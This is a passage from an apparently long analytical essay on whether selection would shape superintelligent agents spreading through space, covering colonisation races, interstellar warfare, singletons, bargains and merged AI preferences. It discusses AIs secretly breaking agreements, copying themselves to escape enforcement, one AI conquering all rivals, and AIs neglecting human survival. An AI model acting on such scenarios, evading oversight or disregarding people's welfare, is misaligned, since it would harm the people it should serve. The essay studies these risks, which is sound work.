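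Distance gives a much larger count. A lineage that crosses a billion light years in hops of ten light years founds 100 million colonies in succession. If it travels a million light years at a time, it founds only a thousand. The greatest possible shift in log-odds is the number of hops multiplied by the advantage per hop. With a heritable advantage of one in a million, it is

- 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100 for hops of ten light years
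- 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 for hops of a million light years

If the two types start with equal shares, a shift of 100 would leave the slower type with about one part in 10⁴³. A shift of 0.001 would raise the faster type's share from 50% to 50.025%.

These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the better type gains on all its rivals with every hop. When only the frontier can grow, an advantage no longer helps an interior colony spread. Even on the frontier, a colony competes mainly with its neighbours. A slow lineage on one side of the expanding sphere can keep moving into the empty space ahead of it, and loses nothing to a fast lineage on the opposite side.

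Geometry shows how far below the bound the real shift could be. Suppose that two types each start with half of a sphere ten light years in radius, that one travels a millionth faster, and that neither can cross the other's territory. The faster type gains only along the border, where its settlers can move slightly sideways and still keep up with the rival frontier. If the two speeds are v₁ and v₂, and the sphere grows from radius r₀ to r, the border turns through an angle, in radians, of

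√((v₁/v₂)² − 1) × ln(r/r₀)

By a billion light years, the angle is about 0.026 radians, or one and a half degrees. The faster type then holds about 51.3% of the frontier, so its log-odds have shifted by 0.05 instead of 100.

The bound is more realistic if probes can fly past occupied stars. By the earlier formula for surrounding a rival, a type that is faster by one part in a million would confine a slower type that started ten light years away to about ten million light years. The number of hops therefore limits selection most reliably when it is small.

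### Launching directly at distant galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation could reach nearly every star it will ever reach in two or three stages. Their plan begins with machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the job takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire self-copying probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe carries fuel only for slowing down.

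The self-copying part of the probe weighs 30 grams in their main model. They base this on nature, where an acorn of about a gram can build an oak. As a cautious upper limit they use 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design. They compare three kinds of braking rocket:

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at launch, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
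| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the energy, 30-gram payload | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time to collect the energy, 500-tonne payload | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

Reaching a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one, because the probe coasts most of the way. On arrival, it builds collectors and launches probes to all the stars around it. This reduces the number of rounds from as many as 100 million to two or three. With an advantage of one in a million per round, three rounds would shift the log-odds by about 0.000003.

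Armstrong and Sandberg use the small number of rounds to argue that colonies would have little opportunity to evolve towards putting expansion above everything else. This holds for small advantages, but a large advantage can spread in a few rounds. If one type founds twice as many colonies as its rival in each of three rounds, its share rises from 50% to 89%.

Direct launch also still allows one-off sorting, because some agents may never launch. Armstrong and Sandberg expect somebody to launch probes in almost any civilisation with the energy of a star or more. Some groups would want to spread, others would want to escape, and the dominant group might send probes everywhere to stop them. An agent that stayed at home would lose nearly everything in a single round.

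The plan's weakest points are the efficiency of its rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with the density of this dust. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the furthest galaxies require about 31 probes each, which they round up to 40. If the dust were ten times denser, the same formula would give about 700 trillion, so they concede that leaving our local group of galaxies would become difficult. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) accepts the basic argument that intergalactic probes are feasible and need little energy, but warns that changes in physics or cosmology could dramatically alter this conclusion.

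Some intermediate stops would be worthwhile even if dust were no problem. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands. A probe launched at half of light speed can reach about four billion light years. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again would extend its range by 86%, and accelerating continuously would extend it by only slightly more, 90%. An agent trying to reach distant galaxies therefore has reason to make a few widely spaced stops rather than millions of short hops.

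Competition can also justify a stop. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups from the same solar system race to a destination 200 light years away. The group with 80% of the resources flies directly at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55 of light speed and would need 361 years if it flew directly. But if it adds a round by first settling nearby stars and using their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years and win.

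The larger group loses because it makes a strategic mistake. If both groups know each other's plans and play equally well, the larger one can aim at the same targets, fly slightly faster and take them all. A small difference in starting wealth could then decide the whole competition in one round. As with inherited territory, this would favour wealth rather than any particular preference. The advantage would disappear if both groups could reach the maximum speed that dust allows.

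### Hanson's colonisation race

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives the main argument that selection would shape the frontier. Probes, which he calls seeds, land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Hanson writes the expected number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next region as

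G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey.

Suppose colonies at the frontier have a G of 3. One of them could launch sooner, with fewer resources gathered, or build faster seeds that each take more resources. Its G might fall to 2, but its successors would pull ahead of everyone else's and find only empty oases. Others could then overtake them in the same way. Speeds stop rising only at the highest average speed at which G is still 1. At that point, each colony puts all its resources into travel and, on average, one of its seeds survives.

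Colonists would be willing to devote far more resources to tougher seeds. If only one seed in a trillion survives a journey with a constant risk per light year, halving the risk raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A seed that is twice as tough is therefore worth making even if it takes up to a million times the resources of an ordinary one. Colonists who fall behind try to catch up, provided they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

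The frontier satisfies Yudkowsky's condition of frequent birth, because every colony there is new. Variation and inheritance are less certain. Hanson assumes that colonists' values are diverse or changeable enough, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier. He does not calculate how much diversity or time selection would need, and his analysis of behaviour behind the frontier gives all colonists the same preferences and technology. The model therefore describes what selection would produce, but it is not evidence that superintelligences would meet the conditions for selection.

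Hanson's colonists choose how far to fly, so Armstrong and Sandberg are not quite right to object that he presupposes short flights and therefore many generations. But every stop takes time, so longer flights raise a lineage's average speed as long as enough seeds survive them. Where dust is thin, the race would therefore favour long flights, leaving fewer rounds in which selection could act on smaller differences. Hanson's prediction that the fastest agents reach the frontier could still be correct, but his argument for it needs either many rounds or agents that started out very fast.

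Even a long race might use fewer resources than Hanson expects. Sandberg calculates that if a maximum speed exists, the resources needed to reach it are very small compared with the space an agent gains, except when agents launch enormous numbers of probes to get through dust, or gamble on extra probes because everyone is already at the speed limit. Shulman argues in a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that extra speed becomes less valuable as the universe fills up, since each new colony can have fewer descendants. His Eudaimonians would therefore stop spending resources on small gains in speed well before they reached the last galaxies.

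Hanson also considers a second wave of slower colonists living on what the first left behind. If the second wave moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume. It would give patient agents another round without a war, but only if the first wave moved on. The race also depends on a lack of coordination. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of colonists' "personalities" would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

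### Attack and defence after territories meet

Hanson's race ends when the frontiers run into each other, as they would in the grabby civilisations model. After that, shares can change only through turnover. His 1998 paper does not model collisions between waves of colonists or differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis.

Superintelligent agents would have plenty of time to compete. Sandberg expects cosmic expansion to separate clusters of galaxies permanently in about 100 billion years. A fleet near light speed needs about a million years to cross a million light years, so there is time for 100,000 such crossings in succession. If all territory changed hands during each crossing, a 1% advantage would shift the log-odds by about 1,000. If only a millionth of the territory changed hands each time, the shift would be 0.001. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a 2026 essay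 whose author warns that he is not a physicist, also describes this long period after colonisation as a time when civilisations could interact.

How much territory changes hands depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. 80,000 Hours considers this question for two civilisations that each use every star in their own galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. If the defender has the advantage, violence is not worthwhile and there should be little of it.

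One reason to expect this is that invaders have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an explanation that an invader can use its home galaxy's launchers to speed up but cannot count on finding any at its destination to slow it down, so its ships must carry their own braking fuel. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that stops a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed must weigh over 13 tonnes at launch, about 450,000 times the payload. At that ratio, 500 tonnes of invading machinery would require a fleet of roughly 230 million tonnes. The machinery would arrive without reinforcements and face a defender with the industry of a galaxy.

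An attacker could avoid needing most of the braking fuel by travelling slowly. At 1% of light speed, the same kind of rocket needs only about 13% extra mass to stop. Crossing a million light years would then take 100 million years, which is still short compared with 100 billion. A slow fleet gives the defender longer to prepare if the defender sees it coming, so the argument from braking fuel also depends on good detection. The argument is weaker still within a galaxy, where a slow ship can reach the next star in a thousand years.

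Sandberg gives another reason to expect claimed territory to be safe. A defender that can turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its resources before it lost them, so the invader would have used up its own resources on the war and gained nothing. As he acknowledges, this does not deter an invader with goals other than resources. An agent that wanted its rival gone could use missiles that strike at close to light speed, since they never have to brake. These attacks would not transfer territory directly, but they could empty systems for others to settle, and so provide the frequent death that Yudkowsky listed as a requirement in 2004.

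Scholars of humanity's future in space disagree about how common such wars would be. Phil Torres, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, argues in Nautilus that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely, even if no aliens can do the same. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture of rivals in permanent fear of one another largely flawed. There are no observations of interstellar war to settle the matter, and the case for defence rests on guesses about the weapons and sensors of civilisations far more advanced than ours.

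Even if attackers did have the advantage, Metzger's prediction about unprepared agents might hold for only one round of competition. The first wars would remove the agents that had neglected their defences, and the survivors might be about equally well prepared. Selection would continue only if some agents kept winning because of traits they passed on, such as a willingness to devote a larger share of their resources to weapons.

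The danger of attack could also change how agents use territory without changing who holds it. A reply in the comments on Reflective Disequilibrium notes that the need for defence might disrupt plans to extract energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. A threatened agent could instead use up its resources quickly, getting less out of them but leaving little for a later conqueror.

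## Whether agreements or central control would stop selection

Races and wars use up resources that competitors could have spent on what they want. Superintelligences would therefore have a reason to stop competing, and according to premise F they could agree to do so. The main doubt is whether separate powers could maintain such an agreement, or whether only a single authority over all of them could stop selection.

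### The case for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways in which competition could produce ever more intelligent forms of life and still eliminate everything people value. Both involve uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. In the first, uploads hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and eventually to make decisions about their lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy may end up consisting of modules that are not conscious, with nobody left to enjoy its wealth. In the second, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

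Bostrom argues only that past progress is no guarantee against either outcome; he doesn't predict them. People in rich countries have fewer children than they could support because human desires evolved before contraception, and human reproduction is slow in any case. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and double their numbers within days. Even expansion at light speed could not supply resources that fast, so the average upload's income would fall until it barely paid for the upload's own computing. Art and humour might survive as ways of showing off ability, like a peacock's tail, but an auditor could check an upload's abilities using fewer resources.

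He calls agents that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic", and considers two ways to protect them. The first is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Error correction could stop random mutations, but learning and new combinations of modules could still produce them, and some people alive today would gladly copy themselves as often as possible. The second is to change which agents succeed, for example through taxes and subsidies. Suppose eudaemonic agents grow by a factor of 1.9 per round, their competitors grow by a factor of 2, and each group holds half of the resources. If the competitors give 2.5% of their resources to the eudaemonic agents after each round, both groups grow by a factor of 1.95 and their shares stay equal.

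But a neighbouring power without the tax still grows by a factor of 2. If the two powers start out equal, the one with the tax holds 22% of their combined resources after 50 rounds and 7% after 100. The tax has stopped selection among individuals inside that power, but selection now acts between the powers instead. A power that foresaw this might abandon the tax before its share fell.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and how territory is allocated. It would have to be free of outside competitors and keep any group inside it from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution, which might mean banning the creation of the most dangerous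 kinds of agent. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce.

This argument assumes that the things worth protecting reduce growth in every round. They would in a subsistence economy, where an upload that spent a tenth of its income on leisure could not pay for its computing. They might not in an expansion through space, since Shulman's Eudaimonians could postpone everything they valued at almost no loss. A singleton would also remove the safeguard that competition provides. Bostrom points out that competitors can overtake or invade a badly run state, and its people can emigrate, but a bad singleton would have no competitors.

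### Bargains between rivals

Peace could also arise without anyone trying to create a government. Bostrom imagines a war in which coalitions bid for the support of unaffiliated agents. If agents could scan each other's minds and control their own motivations, they could commit themselves permanently to one side and prove it. Eudaemonic agents that joined the winning coalition would then be permanently safe, because none of its members could change sides. He counts such an alliance as a kind of singleton, though one formed in a wasteful way. His view is therefore closer than it seems to the view that superintelligences will bargain, since both require a lasting arrangement that covers everyone.

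Rivals could save a lot by agreeing not to race. Suppose two equal rivals each hold 100 units of resources and would each spend 30 of them on racing the other. Their efforts cancel out, so both end up with 70 units and their shares are still equal. If they instead agree in advance to split the total equally, both keep 100 units, about 43% more than the race would leave them. Any split that gives each rival at least 35% of the 200 units leaves both at least as well off as the race would.

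Each rival would be tempted to sign and then race in secret. Suppose a secret racer spends its 30 units and seizes half of its rival's holdings, which leaves it with 120 units and the victim with 50. If the rival finds out in time, it races too, and both end up with 70. If the chance of being found out in time is p, cheating yields 120 − 50p units on average, which is less than the 100 from keeping the agreement once p exceeds 40%. Inspection could therefore deter cheating without detecting every case, though a stronger weapon or a bigger prize would raise the threshold.

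If an agreement fixes each agent's share of resources, every agent's resources change by the same factor. The covariance in the Price equation is then zero for every trait, although preferences and capacities remain as varied as before. The agreement must also cover unclaimed territory, because agents that respected existing borders could still race to claim empty stars.

### Merged preferences and jointly built successors

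A closer form of agreement would combine the rivals into one agent. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes blogger Scott Alexander's example of an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meeting one from the Andromeda Galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the Earth AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could rewrite themselves as a single superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The merged AI could use each resource for the product that resource suited better, and it would present a united front to any third party.

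The parents would have to specify the mix carefully. If their successor maximised 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and could make as many thumbtacks as paperclips from any star, it would make only paperclips. The parents could instead reserve 40% of the stars for thumbtacks. Or they could hold a lottery with 60-40 odds and use all the stars to satisfy the winner's preferences, which would eliminate one set of preferences by chance.

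Stronger agents can also get more from a bargain. If shares depend on who would win a war, the better fighter gets a larger one. An AI that could destroy half of what its partner values could also demand a larger share in return for not doing so. This would be one-off sorting, because the advantage is settled when the agents sign.

Differences in belief could allow selection to continue inside the agreement. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that agents with different beliefs would bet their future influence over a merged agent, which would shift its preferences towards those of whoever predicted better. Suppose two agents start with equal weight, and one gives an event a 60% chance while the other gives it 40%. Each expects to gain from a bet that changes the weights to 60-40 in favour of whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability. If they make a hundred such bets and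 the first agent wins 60, its weight rises to about 99.97%. Agents could avoid this shift by refusing to bet, or by sharing evidence until they agreed.

Some doubt that AIs could merge or verify commitments at all. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that AIs may have no explicit statement of their preferences to combine, and compares reading another AI's code to looking at a person's MRI scan. This objection is serious for AIs built from poorly understood neural networks, but weaker for superintelligences that could design their successors to be easier to inspect. In a related forum discussion, one participant expected AIs whose preferences were easy to separate from the rest of their code to outcompete the others because they could merge. If so, selection would favour the agents most able to merge, and their merging could then end selection.

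Building a successor together would avoid much of the inspection problem. The rivals would negotiate its design, build it where both could watch, and hand over their resources gradually before shutting themselves down. If each transferred a hundredth of its resources at a time, neither could gain much by stopping partway. An agent might still hide something. Another forum participant noted that people have difficulty hiding from a government because they have bodies, whereas an AI that breaks an agreement could copy itself almost anywhere.

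Without enforcement, a bargain can fail even if its odds match those of a war. In one example from these discussions, a country has a 90% chance of conquering its neighbour. To avoid a war, the two agree to roll a ten-sided die, and the stronger country takes over on nine of the ten results. But the stronger country can still attack if it loses the roll, which raises the weaker country's chance of being conquered to 99%. The weaker country would do better to refuse the bargain and fight. Superintelligences could avoid this outcome only if they could bind themselves to accept a loss.

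### Distance, strangers and holdouts

Even a sincere agreement would be hard to enforce across space, since a colony a billion light years away could break it and go unpunished for at least two billion years. Bostrom regards this as a technical problem. A singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to create only successors that share this desire. It could also require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. That chance would have to fall quickly. If it stayed at 1% per generation of colonies, a line of 100 generations would have a 63% chance of defecting at some point. If it started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total chance would never exceed 2%.

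His solution relies on the goal preservation in premise C, because colonies that came to interpret their preferences differently could also interpret the agreement differently. He suggests that a singleton postpone widespread colonisation until it has the necessary technology. For a civilisation with no rival nearby, waiting a million years would reduce the volume it could ever reach by only about 0.02%. But several superintelligences on one planet would have to agree to wait, and any of them could gain by leaving early.

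Civilisations cannot make agreements before they meet. Under Bostrom's definition, many singletons could exist out of contact with one another, but a world government within reach of independent colonies or aliens would not be a singleton. Alexander's two AIs begin to bargain only when they meet. By then, their starting dates and speeds have determined how much each holds, and a treaty that respected existing holdings would make that division permanent.

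Caspar Oesterheld proposes a way to cooperate with distant civilisations without contacting them. On his view, an agent that takes their values into account makes it more likely that others who reason similarly will do the same for it. He argues that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their preferences. A civilisation that accepted this might leave some stars for others, but it would have to guess what they wanted. The proposal could reduce selection among cooperators, but agents that ignored it would have an advantage because they could take the stars that cooperators left.

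A small minority that refuses to sign could undo an agreement. If the signatories stopped growing, a holdout that began with a millionth of all resources and doubled in every round would catch up in about 20 rounds. On a single planet, a coalition a million times larger should be able to stop the holdout while it is small. In space, the coalition would need to prevent the launch, because a probe that left a year early at 0.99 of light speed would stay ahead of a pursuer at 0.999 for 110 years, and one that flew at the highest possible speed could be caught only when it stopped. Once the signatories had claimed all the territory, a holdout could grow only by conquest, so the agreement would be much safer if territory were easy to defend.

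Central control could also begin with conquest. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on whether one AI would come to dominate the others, uses models whose main quantities are how long an attack takes to develop, how long the defence takes, and how far the defender lags behind. Suppose an attack takes twelve months to develop and the defence takes six. A defender that starts three months after the attacker finishes in month nine, before the attack is ready, but one that starts eight months after the attacker finishes in month fourteen and is exposed for two months. If the attacker used those two months to take everything, selection between rivals would end, but only because one round of competition had eliminated all but one of them.

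Opponents might later adapt to a ruler that stayed the same. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared an oppressive AI with fixed goals to a cheetah that cannot respond when gazelles learn new ways to escape. The commenter argued that the AI must either stay the same and become vulnerable, or change and lose the goals that made its rule permanent. But an agent can change its methods while keeping its goals. Another participant suggested that AI might change too fast for humans to adapt meaningfully, much as other mammals have failed to keep up with humans. A ruler that controlled its opponents' reproduction, as a breeder does with animals, could prevent them from accumulating improvements.

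### Selection before agreement is possible

Human experience suggests that coordination improves gradually. In a forum discussion of AI cooperation, one participant observed that hunter-gatherers coordinate in ways a tiger presumably can't understand, that farming societies raised armies no tribe could match, and that European powers divided up much of the world while fighting one another. Each group coordinated well against less organised outsiders, but none achieved lasting peace among its own members. This pattern supports the view that superintelligences would coordinate better than people do, but not that they would stop competing.

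A participant in another online discussion would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate well enough to avoid wasteful races. On this view, the outcome depends on how much selection occurs while AIs are still building other AIs and cannot yet make binding agreements, because a later agreement would protect the preferences that did best in that period.

The timing of an agreement could greatly affect how much each lineage keeps. In the earlier example, one lineage consumes 5% of its resources every round and the other invests everything. If they start out equal and agree to fix their shares after ten rounds, the lineage that consumes keeps 37%. After fifty rounds it would keep only 7%, and after two hundred about one part in 29,000. Until shares are fixed, partial agreements would slow selection. If the lineages shielded nine tenths of their resources from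 competition, selection would proceed at roughly a tenth of the speed.

The participant worried that a slight concern for human welfare would disappear in this period. Another replied that AIs could pursue power first and act on their concern later, much like the Eudaimonians. Weak concern would also put an AI at little disadvantage in the race. If an AI spent a millionth of its resources on humans in every round, its share would fall only from 50% to about 49.999% after fifty rounds.

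An AI willing to use only a millionth of its resources to keep people alive might not save anyone. If AIs raced to produce energy until the oceans boiled, people would need enormous shelters to survive, and these would take more than a millionth of the AI's resources. People could then die even though selection had barely reduced the AIs' concern for them. The participant who gave this example expected AIs to reach an agreement before competition became that destructive.

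### Whether competition would favour cooperative values

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge questioned the usual fear that competition among many AIs would make them all identical maximisers of power and destroy recognisable values. He considered a world of perhaps trillions of AIs in which none dominates, which he calls "AI polytheism". He pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single super-plankton has replaced them. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others benefit more from specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads.

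The example is good evidence that variety can survive hard competition, but variety can survive even if every original type is replaced. The mechanism also requires competitors to affect one another, so two civilisations that expanded into separate regions of empty space would not be subject to it until they met.

Millidge also argues that competition produced much of what we value in people. Groups whose members helped one another could defeat individuals who did not, so evolution favoured friendship and kindness, along with anger at cheats. He thinks similar values could evolve among AIs under suitable conditions, though he sees reasons why several of those conditions might not hold.

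| Condition for cooperative values | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One AI could become stronger than all the others combined. |
| Gains from cooperation | AIs that each want only one thing may have little to trade. |
| A need to deter cheating | Perfect monitoring could make cheating impossible, and many values exist to prevent it. |
| Memory and reputation | AIs could remember every past dealing. |
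| Good communication | AIs could transfer their internal states directly. |
| Limited computing power | An AI that could calculate the best moment to betray a partner would need no general rule against betrayal. |

Millidge suspects that AIs would cooperate more than humans do. A pharaoh who sent out an army risked a rebellion by its general, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. AIs might therefore merge into much larger minds, whose values would have to offer something to every mind that joined. He thinks this could eventually lead back to a singleton.

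The speed of light would limit how closely the parts of such a mind could coordinate. A mind spread around a star might need minutes for each thought, and one that included Alpha Centauri would need years. Distant parts would have to act on their own, and some might begin to reproduce for their own benefit, which he calls "mind cancer". An AI that expected a distant colony to diverge too far might decide not to found it.

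Critics in the discussion that followed distinguished valuing friendship for its own sake from cooperating for advantage. An AI that cooperated only for advantage would betray its partners as soon as betrayal benefited it more. Others noted that AIs might cooperate only with each other. Humans cooperate on a vast scale, but this has not protected most other animals.

For new cooperative drives to evolve, cumulative selection would also have to act on values that still varied, as they might among early AIs. Superintelligences that copied their preferences exactly would not acquire such drives by accident. Competition could favour those that were already cooperative, but a strategic agent that cared only about paperclips could keep its promises equally well while that was useful. It would have much more reason to protect its reputation by keeping them on a crowded planet, where the same agents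 met repeatedly, than between galaxies whose owners might meet once in a billion years.
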